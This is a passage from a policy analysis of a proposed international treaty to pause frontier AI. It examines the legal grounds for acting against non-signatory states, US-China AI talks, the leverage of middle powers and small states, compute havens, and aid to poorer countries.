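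Another group of critics would restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow improvements in training methods. One of them thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. It would fit the treatment of non-members better than Plan A, under which factories keep producing more chips, so smugglers have more to steal and a non-member's small share of the total amounts to more chips. With fewer new chips, the stock outside the deal would shrink as old ones wore out. But countries that had hoped to buy chips in return for cooperating would have less to gain.

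### The legal basis for acting against a country that hasn't signed

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no "obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". The United States and China could agree that nobody may train a model above 10^24 FLOP, but India would have no duty to obey unless it accepted the rule. However, the legality of many of the coalition's measures depends on what its members are allowed to do, not on whether India has such a duty.

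Refusing to sell chips is the easiest measure to justify, since governments can generally choose what they trade and with whom. The International Court of Justice found that the United States embargo on Nicaragua in the 1980s broke a treaty between the two countries but not the general rule against interfering in another state's affairs.

Most countries have agreed to World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, though, which normally forbid bans on exports and imports except to protect a country's essential security interests. A WTO panel decided in 2019 that panels could review how a government used this exception, but the United States disputes that. A non-party could therefore bring a case against the coalition, but it would probably wait a long time for a remedy. The WTO's appeals court has had no judges since 2020, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing.

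Members can also ban their own citizens and companies from helping a forbidden project abroad. Spying is common, and international law has no clear general ban on it.

Sabotage and military attacks are much harder to justify. The UN Charter forbids force against another state unless the Security Council authorises it or the attacker acts in self-defence. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, and argue that the speed and scale of the threat may require members to act before superintelligence exists. But Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen and there is no other way to stop it. A training run that might produce a dangerous system in a year doesn't easily meet that test, especially if its developers don't intend to hurt anyone.

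The closest precedents are discouraging for the coalition. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, the Stuxnet computer program that reportedly destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that powerful countries have taken such action, but many governments considered the strikes illegal.

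International law also allows a state to break some of its obligations out of "necessity", if it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The coalition might use this exception to justify a limited cyberattack on a non-member, but necessity can't excuse aggression, and many governments would dispute how imminent the danger was.

The members also cannot solve the problem by agreeing among themselves. Under Article XII, they would promise not to treat one another's protective actions as aggression. That might stop a member from complaining if it became the target, but it would not reduce the rights of a country that had never signed.

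The strongest legal basis would be a decision by the Security Council. The Council could declare that AI development beyond a certain level is a threat to peace, and order every UN member to stop it. It has already imposed similar duties on North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. After the country's nuclear test in 2006, Resolution 1718 ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons and imposed sanctions on it. A resolution on AI would need nine of the Council's 15 votes, and Russia, Britain or France could veto it to protect itself or an ally. The draft treaty would have its members appeal to the Council before taking protective action if there was time, but would let them act without the Council's approval.

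Scher and colleagues answer that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks it must to survive, so it is better to write the rules down. Potential hold-outs would then know what to expect, and the treaty could limit who attacks what and for how long. This is sensible as deterrence, but it doesn't make an attack lawful. A government that doubts the danger of superintelligence would probably see Article XII as two superpowers giving themselves permission to bomb others.

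### Force against a nuclear-armed country

Seven countries besides the United States and China have nuclear weapons: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. None of the countries whose nuclear sites were attacked in the precedents above had a nuclear weapon. After North Korea tested one in 2006, its opponents used sanctions and diplomacy but never bombed its nuclear sites.

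Whether the coalition would carry out a threat against a nuclear-armed hold-out depends on how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence is. Suppose that *D* is the loss from an AI disaster and *N* the loss from a nuclear war. Ignoring other costs, a strike on a data centre is worthwhile only if the chance that it starts a nuclear war is below

chance that the project ends in disaster × chance that the strike prevents it × (*D* ÷ *N*)

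Suppose a nuclear war would be a tenth as bad as human extinction and a strike would have an even chance of success. Leaders who thought the project had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone should then accept up to a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war. If they put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent, they should accept no more than a 0.5 per cent chance of war. These numbers are invented, but they show how a threat that one government means seriously could seem absurd to another. The hold-out has to guess how worried the coalition's leaders are, and it will probably assume that they worry about as little as it does.

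Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understand the danger of superintelligence to be willing to use limited force. They think the threat of force is necessary because some governments will wrongly see superintelligence as a benefit. They admit that sanctions failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. They don't discuss in detail what the coalition should do about a hold-out that could answer an airstrike with a nuclear missile.

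A cyberattack would be less likely to start a war, particularly if the victim couldn't tell who was responsible. But sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. A single attack would also give the hold-out a reason to move its chips to smaller or better-hidden sites.

The coalition's best option would be to keep a nuclear-armed non-member from getting enough chips. None of the seven nuclear-armed states besides the United States and China makes advanced AI chips in large numbers. Russia and North Korea would struggle to get them, and Pakistan has few. India, France, Britain and Israel have better access to chips and many more skilled engineers, so the coalition would have good reason to bring them in as founding members. India looks like the hardest case, since it has a huge market, wants a large AI industry, and has already won an exception from the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

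A country without nuclear weapons could also have an ally that has them. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia, which plans to buy very large numbers of AI chips, signed a defence pact with Pakistan. The two countries agreed to treat an attack on either as an attack on both. It isn't clear whether the pact covers nuclear weapons, but anyone planning to bomb a Saudi data centre would have to consider that it might.

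### Whether the two powers would protect their friends

The draft treaty assumes that the United States and China will both put the pause ahead of their other interests. Their record on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is mixed. China voted for many rounds of UN sanctions on North Korea, its neighbour and ally, but joined Russia in vetoing a new round in 2022. The United States has never seriously tried to make Israel give up its nuclear weapons, and it pressed other suppliers to resume nuclear trade with India.

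Because the Executive Council needs consensus, each superpower could veto collective action against one of its partners. Article XII lets any member get around the veto by acting alone, but that could be more dangerous. Suppose Chinese intelligence found a forbidden training run at a data centre in Abu Dhabi and Washington didn't believe the evidence. The treaty would allow China to destroy the site. The United States would have promised not to retaliate, although American companies own many of the chips there and American forces use an air base nearby. Neither government seems likely to rely on that promise.

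Scher and colleagues give two answers to this worry. First, a superintelligence built by a country under a superpower's protection would be as dangerous to that superpower as to everyone else, so the protector would have its own reason to stop the project. Second, the technical body would pass all its information unfiltered to both governments, making it harder for either to claim ignorance. A protector can often act more quietly and effectively than an enemy, as when American pressure ended the nuclear weapons programmes of Taiwan and South Korea.

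The first answer works only if both governments fear superintelligence more than losing an ally. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt. A government only half convinced of the danger might sign the treaty and enforce it strictly against its rival's allies, while giving its own allies the benefit of the doubt.

At present the two countries use their influence over third countries mainly against each other. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes the step as a limit on several countries that provide such access. The measure resembles the controls a pause treaty would need, but it targets China, which would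 have to found the treaty with the United States.

### How far the talks have come

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Shortly before their September summit in Washington, Bessent said officials had discussed a system for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new limits.

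The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council to an "AI Dialogue".

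The American name is misleading because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including the systems people already use. The name doesn't mean that either government has agreed to do anything about AI that is smarter than humans at everything.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to reduce shared risks and avoid misunderstandings, and that the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

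When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi again called for the two countries to work together on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

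But Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he did acknowledge that AI has "some bad elements" and that governments must manage them carefully. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unsettled.

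On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next session of the US-China AI dialogue as upcoming. Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

All of this is far from a pause treaty. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that begins with joint declarations and monitoring, followed by secure communication channels, advance notice of large training runs and confidential lists of data centres. The two countries would negotiate limits on training only after these steps, then try out inspections and finally put the treaty into effect. The incident channel and the military statement belong to the early steps. The two governments have not yet announced a training limit, a register of chips or a common policy towards third countries.

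Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they still have to settle a set of tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

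## What countries with few data centres can contribute, withhold or demand

If the United States and China agreed on a pause, they would need help from countries that own hardly any AI chips. That help would include chipmaking machines, access for inspectors and laws against forbidden research. If they never agree, some of these countries might try to start a treaty without the United States and China.

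The more influential countries with few data centres are usually called middle powers, but Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment notes that there is no agreed definition or list, and that countries can simply claim the label. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer, but whose market, regional influence or regulation affects how companies use their models. Vanuatu wouldn't qualify, yet the parties to a pause treaty might still want something from it, so sorting countries by what they hold is more useful here.

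| What the country holds | Example | How it could help a pause | How it could undermine one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supply chokepoint | Netherlands | Stop selling and servicing chipmaking machines | Keep supplying factories that inspectors can't enter |
| Money, land or electricity | Finland | Host data centres that all sides can inspect | Host data centres that nobody can inspect |
| Skilled researchers | Poland | Supply inspectors and safety researchers | Let its citizens continue banned research |
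| Mainly a vote and a territory | Vanuatu | Support the treaty at the UN and close legal loopholes | Register companies, or sell passports, to people avoiding the rules |

The Netherlands has the most leverage of these four because of ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines. The machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a Dutch refusal to supply and service them would gradually affect existing chip factories as well as new ones. The country also has a lot to lose, since ASML sold more than €30 billion worth of equipment and services in 2025 and much of the demand comes from AI. The Dutch government could reasonably ask for compensation, or for a vote on how many machines the company may sell.

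Finland has cool weather, a good electricity grid and a stable government. In the Carnegie Endowment's financial model of data centres, a one-year delay to American projects would leave Finland, Canada, India and the United Arab Emirates ahead of the United States. A pause would delay frontier projects in member countries for much longer than a year, so investors would seriously consider any of these four countries that stayed out of the treaty.

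AI researchers are more widely spread than AI chips. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The count is generous because many of them now work for American companies, but it shows how many could go home. Poland, for instance, has few AI chips, but OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Jakub Pachocki, who became the company's chief scientist in 2024, both grew up there.

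### Which countries could become havens

A merchant ship is subject to the law of the country where its owner registers it. Many owners choose Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, which offer low taxes and convenient rules to ships that may never visit them. These three "flags of convenience" cover more than two-fifths of the world's shipping capacity. Vanuatu runs a smaller registry of the same kind.

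A haven for AI could offer either a legal address or a place to put the machines. A country needs no chips to offer a legal address. A company could register in Vanuatu, employ researchers who live in several other countries and rent chips in another. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX did something similar in 2021, when it moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas, which had just passed a law for such businesses.

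Small territories can earn a lot from legal services of this kind. Anguilla, a Caribbean island with about 16,000 people, made roughly $39 million in 2024 from web addresses ending in ".ai", nearly a quarter of its government's revenue. Vanuatu has sold citizenship to foreigners, which led the European Union to end visa-free travel for Vanuatu's citizens in 2024. A researcher who bought citizenship elsewhere and gave up their American citizenship would be harder for an American court to reach.

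Bitcoin mining, which also needs a lot of chips and electricity, shows how fast a physical haven can grow. When China banned it in 2021, some miners moved to Kazakhstan, which had cheap coal power. Its share of the world's mining rose from about 8 per cent in April to 18 per cent in August, while the American share doubled to 35 per cent. Kazakhstan's grid could not meet the demand, and the authorities cut miners off the following winter. Other miners stayed in China, where hidden operations accounted for about a fifth of the world's mining by early 2022.

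Anyone could buy second-hand cryptocurrency mining machines, though, whereas inspectors would track AI chips from the factory. A country that wanted to become a physical haven would have to collect its chips before tracking began. The most likely candidates already have some AI data centres, spare electricity and little government scrutiny. Malaysia has been a route for smuggled chips, and the Gulf states have very large data centre projects under way. Vanuatu has almost none of what a physical haven needs.

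Shipping also offers a remedy for legal havens. Members of the main conventions on safety and pollution inspect foreign ships in their ports, and they must not treat ships from non-member countries more favourably than their own. Data centres don't enter ports, but their owners need chips, spare parts, banks and customers. If members of a pause treaty applied its rules based on who owned and used the chips, rather than where the company was registered, registering in Vanuatu would do little to help a company avoid them.

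### A treaty without the superpowers

Supporters of the middle-power proposal from the first section think that without it, a country that can neither win an AI race nor stop it may have to ally itself with a superpower, and hope that the superpower keeps its AI under control and later respects its allies' independence. They call this "Vassal's Wager". They think most countries would do better to band together and try to stop everyone, including the United States and China, from racing.

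Members would accept inspections and limits much like MIRI's and press other countries to do the same. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. The agreement would also list dangerous kinds of research and a penalty for each. The penalties would start with stricter export controls, then move to sanctions on particular people or companies, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

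All members would impose each penalty together, partly so that a superpower couldn't single out one of them for revenge. They wouldn't have to impose any penalties until the agreement covered 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. The first governments to sign could therefore show their support without confronting a superpower alone.

As the coalition grew, staying outside would do a country more harm. Eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining first, leaving it isolated from nearly the whole world. The proposal's supporters hope that the two would then stop racing and join.

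The population threshold is harder to reach than it looks. The next table gives rough shares, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Countries | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% |
| Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 12% | 4% |
| India | 4% | 18% |
| Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria, Mexico and the Philippines | 5% | 12% |

The rich countries in the first two rows easily pass the GDP test but have less than half the required population, so they would have to bring in India or several other large developing countries. This gives poorer countries a strong bargaining position, even if they own few chips.

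### Whether the coalition could win, and stay together

Europe, Japan and South Korea supply much of what American AI companies depend on. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists lithography machines, optics, measuring equipment, materials, silicon wafers and memory. If these countries stopped supplying them, production of advanced chips outside China would fall sharply within months.

However, the chips already in the United States would keep working. If the country has 72 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, it has about 14 million, which could in principle complete a training run of 10^28 FLOP in three weeks. An embargo would slow a superpower's AI development over several years, but it could not stop a project that was nearly finished.

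Trade penalties have a similar limit. The earlier formula for staying out of a pause valued a victory at 100, a disaster at −900 and a small penalty at −1. If economic isolation is valued at −20, a government certain to succeed would stay out only if it put the chance of disaster below 8 per cent, rather than 10 per cent without a penalty. With only an even chance of success, the threshold would fall to 6 per cent. Isolation would therefore sway governments that already took the danger fairly seriously, but not those that put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent.

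That calculation also assumes everyone else has stopped. A superpower whose rival was still racing would have another reason to accept isolation, especially if it expected to finish within a few years. The proposal's supporters acknowledge that economic pressure might then fail, and hope a slowdown would give middle powers time to prepare military threats. Hardly any middle powers have the forces to threaten the United States or China.

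Limits on imports might work better than limits on exports. Alphabet, for example, earns about half its revenue outside the United States, and the EU's public authorities alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services each year. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes the policy writer Anton Leicht's view that regulation by middle powers never did much to constrain frontier development and is now counterproductive. Leicht also thinks these countries' drive for AI sovereignty is misguided and leaves them on a "permanent periphery".

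The United States could respond quickly. Brookings expects that even a cautious effort by middle powers to build up their own AI industries might lead Washington to restrict advanced chips, tighten cloud contracts, impose tariffs or use its military alliances to discourage members. Washington could also cut off access to AI models. In June 2026 an American directive required Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

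Members can promise to share the losses from retaliation, but the United States can still make each of them a separate offer. An ally that depends on American troops might leave the coalition in return for chips and a security guarantee. Heavy penalties for leaving could help, though they would also make governments more reluctant to sign. Supporters of the proposal admit that the coalition would hold only if its leaders were deeply convinced that superintelligence threatened them, even if a friendly country built it.

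Recent events suggest that most governments aren't ready for a middle-power pause yet. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that works on secure supply chains for AI. Japan and South Korea were among its early members, and the European Union joined in June 2026 after initial opposition from France. According to Brookings, the US State Department has drafted a letter telling countries that they can't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was probably aimed at an AI organisation that China launched in July with 29 founding members, including Kazakhstan, which has also joined Pax Silica. But the wording could also cover a middle-power pause, and it isn't publicly known whether the department will send the letter.

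Alex Capri expects long-standing alliances and mistrust of Beijing to keep many middle powers close to American companies. He suggests in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that these countries could still join as many AI safety groups as possible. That would be harder if the biggest groups barred their members from joining others.

Many potential members also want more AI of their own. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots, plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, the cluster could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a day. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* argues that mid-sized economies should combine their resources to challenge the two leaders, because they become dependent if they use American or Chinese AI and weaker if they avoid it. A coalition formed for this purpose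 could become a third competitor in the race.

The middle powers probably have enough leverage to make an AI race slower and more expensive, but not enough to stop one by themselves. Their best chance is to act before either superpower thinks it is close to winning.

### A shared authority over compute, and Britain's Manchester Compact

A more ambitious proposal would put most frontier computing power under an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). The IOCCR would gather the chips at a few monitored sites, far from large cities, and develop AI there with safety as the priority. Governments could use the resulting models for approved purposes. Over time, they would regain control of more of the chips, under quotas that took account of population and need.

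The IOCCR could cut a country off from its models or chips. Its members could also shut down computing sites remotely, and the agreement of only 30 per cent of members might be enough. With that threshold, 30 small countries in a 100-member organisation could shut down the world's most advanced AI project. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, only the United States and China have a veto. A low threshold makes it hard for a few powerful states to protect a dangerous project, but it also lets a minority threaten a shutdown to win concessions on other issues.

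The proposal's model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put heavy industry in six countries, including France and West Germany, under a common authority. France suggested it in May 1950, and it was operating by the summer of 1952. That was quick, but the countries were neighbours, the United States supported the plan, and no country could expect to control the world through coal and steel. Rendall and colleagues think an international monopoly on advanced AI would run into some of the same obstacles as the Baruch Plan for atomic energy.

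France, Britain and the EU, or any other willing countries, could start this process. They would form an open coalition, announce in advance which kinds of AI development they considered threatening, and list the steps they might take in response, ending with missile strikes on data centres. The French and British nuclear arsenals are meant to deter retaliation. The plan gives countries that don't lead in AI more military leverage than trade sanctions do, but it would have two American allies threaten American data centres, which neither currently seems likely to do.

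Britain has chosen a much milder approach. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the country would use its presidency of the G20, the forum of major economies, to work for a global AI agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, writes that Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker". On 30 November Burnham gave the planned agreement a name, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

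- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Read strictly, the first guardrail would forbid superintelligence until someone knew how to control it. But the announcement contains no limit on training runs, no register of chips and no penalty for countries that refuse. Governments could accept this wording whether they want a pause or oppose one, which makes agreement easier but less useful. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami.

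| Plan | Who starts it | What members control | Pressure on the superpowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-power agreement | Countries with 20% of world GDP and population | AI research and trade in chips and AI services | Penalties up to economic isolation |
| IOCCR | France, Britain and the EU, or other willing countries | Most of the world's frontier compute | Restrictions, sabotage and, in extreme cases, strikes |
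| Manchester Compact | Britain, through the G20 | Common safety principles and standards | Persuasion |

The G20 includes the United States, China, India, several other large developing countries, the EU and the African Union. Taiwan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not members. The group usually produces political promises, and because it works by consensus, a single reluctant government could weaken the text. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Britain will therefore be asking other countries to accept principles it has not yet made binding at home.

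The Manchester Compact could help a later pause. Inspectors need agreed ways to test models and report incidents, and the AI Security Institute is offering its expertise to other countries. Governments that cannot afford such an institute might find that expertise more useful than a declaration.

### Why poorer countries might refuse

MIRI expects small countries to be the most hesitant about its proposed treaty, because monitoring would cost them a lot relative to their economies and they have few intelligence officers to do it. Vanuatu's GDP, for example, is about $1.2 billion, so a monitoring office that cost $5 million a year would take about 0.4 per cent of it. The same share of US GDP would be some $130 billion.

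This problem looks solvable. MIRI expects the large founding members to do most of the early monitoring. A country with no AI data centres would need little more than customs records and a promise to admit inspectors. The treaty could also suspend most inspection duties for such a country, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for countries without a nuclear industry.

The loss of future AI is a more serious objection. A country with few doctors and teachers might gain more from better AI than a country with plenty of both. Under MIRI's plan people could still use existing models, which many poor countries have barely begun to do. These countries might lose little in the first few years of a pause, but they could lose a great deal if it lasted for decades.

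The treaty would also preserve the lead of the countries that already have the most AI compute. The United States has received about 76 times as much new AI compute per person since 2022 as the countries outside the two superpowers. Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues would let only parties to the treaty own or run chips that could, if unsupervised, lead to superintelligence. From a poor country's point of view, the states that caused the problem would keep most of the chips and decide who else could have any.

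India made much the same complaint about the privileges the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the five nuclear powers. A pause would be fairer than that treaty in one respect, because it would stop the leading countries from developing more capable models. Other countries could still download published models, so the gap in models might narrow, though the gap in hardware would remain.

Voting rules matter for the same reason. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, bans on dangerous methods follow the wishes of a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power. Poor countries would have little weight. Critics also point out that the plan has very little detail on how these decisions would be made.

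Governments in the Global South, loosely the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, have mostly asked for access to AI and a say in its rules. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly approved a Chinese resolution, sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries build their AI abilities. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were most lacking. African governments meeting in Kigali that April called for a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent.

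India hosted the next summit in February 2026, the first in the series held in a developing country. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The text promotes wider access to AI resources, along with growth, skills and trustworthy systems, and all its commitments are voluntary. None of these documents contains a call for a pause. Michael Kratsios, an American official, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

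This may be partly because many countries were left out of earlier talks. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven recent international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had taken part in none of them. A government that first hears of a pause when two superpowers present a finished treaty has good reason to suspect that the treaty serves their interests.

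### What they could get in return

Most draft treaties offer something to countries that give up the chance to build frontier AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early proposal that borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, has an article on sharing the benefits of safe AI. MIRI's proposal offers shared computing clusters and technical help. The IOCCR would go further, since its quotas could eventually give a populous country more compute than it could have bought.

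As written, Plan A is also generous to other countries. They would agree to follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI models and a share of the wealth AI produces. By 2040 the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Based on UN population projections for that year, the United States would then have about 16 times as much compute per person as the rest of the world excluding China, down from 76 times today.

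However, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes these countries as observers who can sort of vote but not really. It calls the shared benefits a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since no country besides the United States and China can do much with AI. It describes the other places that design and make AI chips as "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman thinks this kind of reasoning assumes away the hardest part. In his view, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU would all bargain over technology, exemptions and security guarantees.

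If the United States and China set aside 1 per cent of their compute for other members, or about 164,000 H100-equivalents, it would be worth roughly $2.9 billion a year at a rent of $2 an hour each. That is nine times the annual budget of the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, but less than 50 cents a year for each person outside the two countries. If all of it went to the 700 million or so people in the poorest countries, they would each get about $4 worth a year.

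Compute is also of limited use without reliable electricity, internet connections and trained staff. Many poor countries would probably prefer money, or finished services such as a medical assistant in local languages. Providing these would also help the treaty, because the chips could stay in data centres that inspectors monitor.

The recipients would have to trust that the help would arrive. In 2009 rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and reached that sum two years late. A share of future AI profits would be even less certain, because a pause would reduce those profits. A fixed payment that began on the day a country joined would be easier to trust.

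### Neutral hosts for data centres and inspectors

Some countries could be useful because of where they are. Plan A would put most of America's data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and most of China's in Canada, next to the United States. If either superpower broke the deal, the other could quickly destroy the violator's data centres. As an extra safeguard, the chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other side. The AI Futures Project calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Mongolia and Canada would receive payments, jobs and a share in the new AI economy.

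Plan A needs such a drastic threat because it continues the build-up of data centres while holding back improvements in software. The world's total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought points out that if the deal then collapsed, somebody could use these chips to race to superintelligence. It estimates, using the AI Futures Project's own assumptions, that the race would go 25 times as fast in 2033 as it would without the build-up, and about 600 times as fast in 2040.

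The side that detected cheating would therefore have to act almost at once, and it might not want to. Destroying the other side's data centres would mean losing its own, leaving each country with the older chips it had stored. Forethought calculates that this would reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth of it, so China would have a strong reason not to carry out its threat. Forethought also worries about a third bloc. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres near China, the United States would depend on China to destroy them.

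Friedman objects that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient locations, though they have interests of their own. Their governments might refuse to host targets for foreign missiles, or demand a vote on when anyone could fire. Friedman also thinks that exposed data centres would make a country more likely to strike or seize them first, or to destroy them in a false alarm. If the chance of a disastrous false alarm were 1 per cent a year, it would be about 10 per cent over ten years.

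Mongolia also has practical problems as a host. Its peak electricity demand is less than two gigawatts, and a million H100-equivalents would need about one gigawatt. Its only neighbours are Russia and China, so the United States would have to bring in every chip through one of them. Mongolia would depend heavily on China, which may be why it suits the plan, but it would hardly be neutral.

A more modest version might work better. Several countries that both sides trust could each host a few data centres for safety research, with inspectors from every member. None of these sites would need to be easy to attack. The host would control the power supply and could switch it off if the inspectors found a violation.

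A treaty would also need a headquarters for its inspectors. The IAEA's nuclear inspectors work from Vienna and the chemical weapons inspectors from The Hague, although neither Austria nor the Netherlands owns such weapons. A country that owns no AI chips could likewise host an AI inspectorate, but it would have to give visas to experts from every member and protect their data from spies.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers can't verify each other's claims about AI, well-connected countries with good technical skills can mediate between them and certify what they have done. It compares South Korea, Singapore and India, which have gained influence by delaying commitments, siding with different powers on different issues, and making rival systems of rules compatible. It is less clear whether these habits would make them acceptable as inspectors. China may not trust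 South Korea, because American troops are stationed there. Singapore has closer ties with both sides, but it wants to attract data centres.

Some very small countries already help detect secret nuclear tests. The monitoring network has stations in about 90 countries, including Pacific states such as Kiribati. A station in the Pacific would be much less useful to AI inspectors, because a training run, unlike a nuclear explosion, doesn't shake the ground thousands of kilometres away.

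### Vanuatu and the climate opinion

Dean Ball's remark about Vanuatu in Marginal Revolution is right about data centres, but Vanuatu has already affected the law on climate change, another global danger that it did almost nothing to cause.

In 2019 law students from several Pacific countries began a campaign to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice. Vanuatu's government took up the campaign and spent years gathering support. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly agreed, without a vote, to ask the court what international law requires states to do about climate change. More than 130 countries had sponsored the request. Each country has one vote in the Assembly, and none has a veto.

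In July 2025, the court's 15 judges answered unanimously that every state has a duty to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate, which includes regulating private companies. This duty exists in customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, as well as in the climate treaties. A country outside those treaties can meet its duty by cooperating as fully as a member would. If it doesn't, it must show another way that its policies are good enough. A state that breaks the duty may have to stop the harm and pay compensation.

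A similar opinion on AI could fill a gap in a pause treaty, which can't create duties for countries that haven't joined. If the court said that every government must take proper care to stop companies on its territory from building systems that could cause a catastrophe abroad, members could argue that a non-party hosting such a project was breaking the law. The opinion would also give sanctions a better legal basis, but it would not make an armed attack lawful.

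The climate opinion is a limited precedent. It is not binding, and the United States still left the Paris Agreement six months later. The judges could also rely on decades of agreed climate science, whereas experts disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be and how soon anyone could build it. A UN scientific panel on AI might eventually narrow that disagreement. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, over American objections.

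Small states have also lost at the International Court of Justice. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed countries for failing to disarm. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, and in 2016 the court dismissed them without deciding whether the three had broken the law.

Time may be the biggest obstacle. The court took more than two years to answer the General Assembly's question on climate, and the students had started their campaign about four years before the Assembly asked it. Vanuatu or another small state could start gathering support for a question on AI now, without waiting for the United States and China to agree on a treaty.

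## Rules for entry into force, later accession and withdrawal

Signing a treaty does not usually bind a government. The government must also ratify it, which in many countries takes a vote in parliament, and the treaty has no force until enough other governments have ratified it too. The entry-into-force rule sets which or how many governments must ratify. If the treaty can't start without a particular state, that state can delay it or demand something in return for ratifying.

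### How earlier treaties took effect

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Time from adoption to taking effect | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
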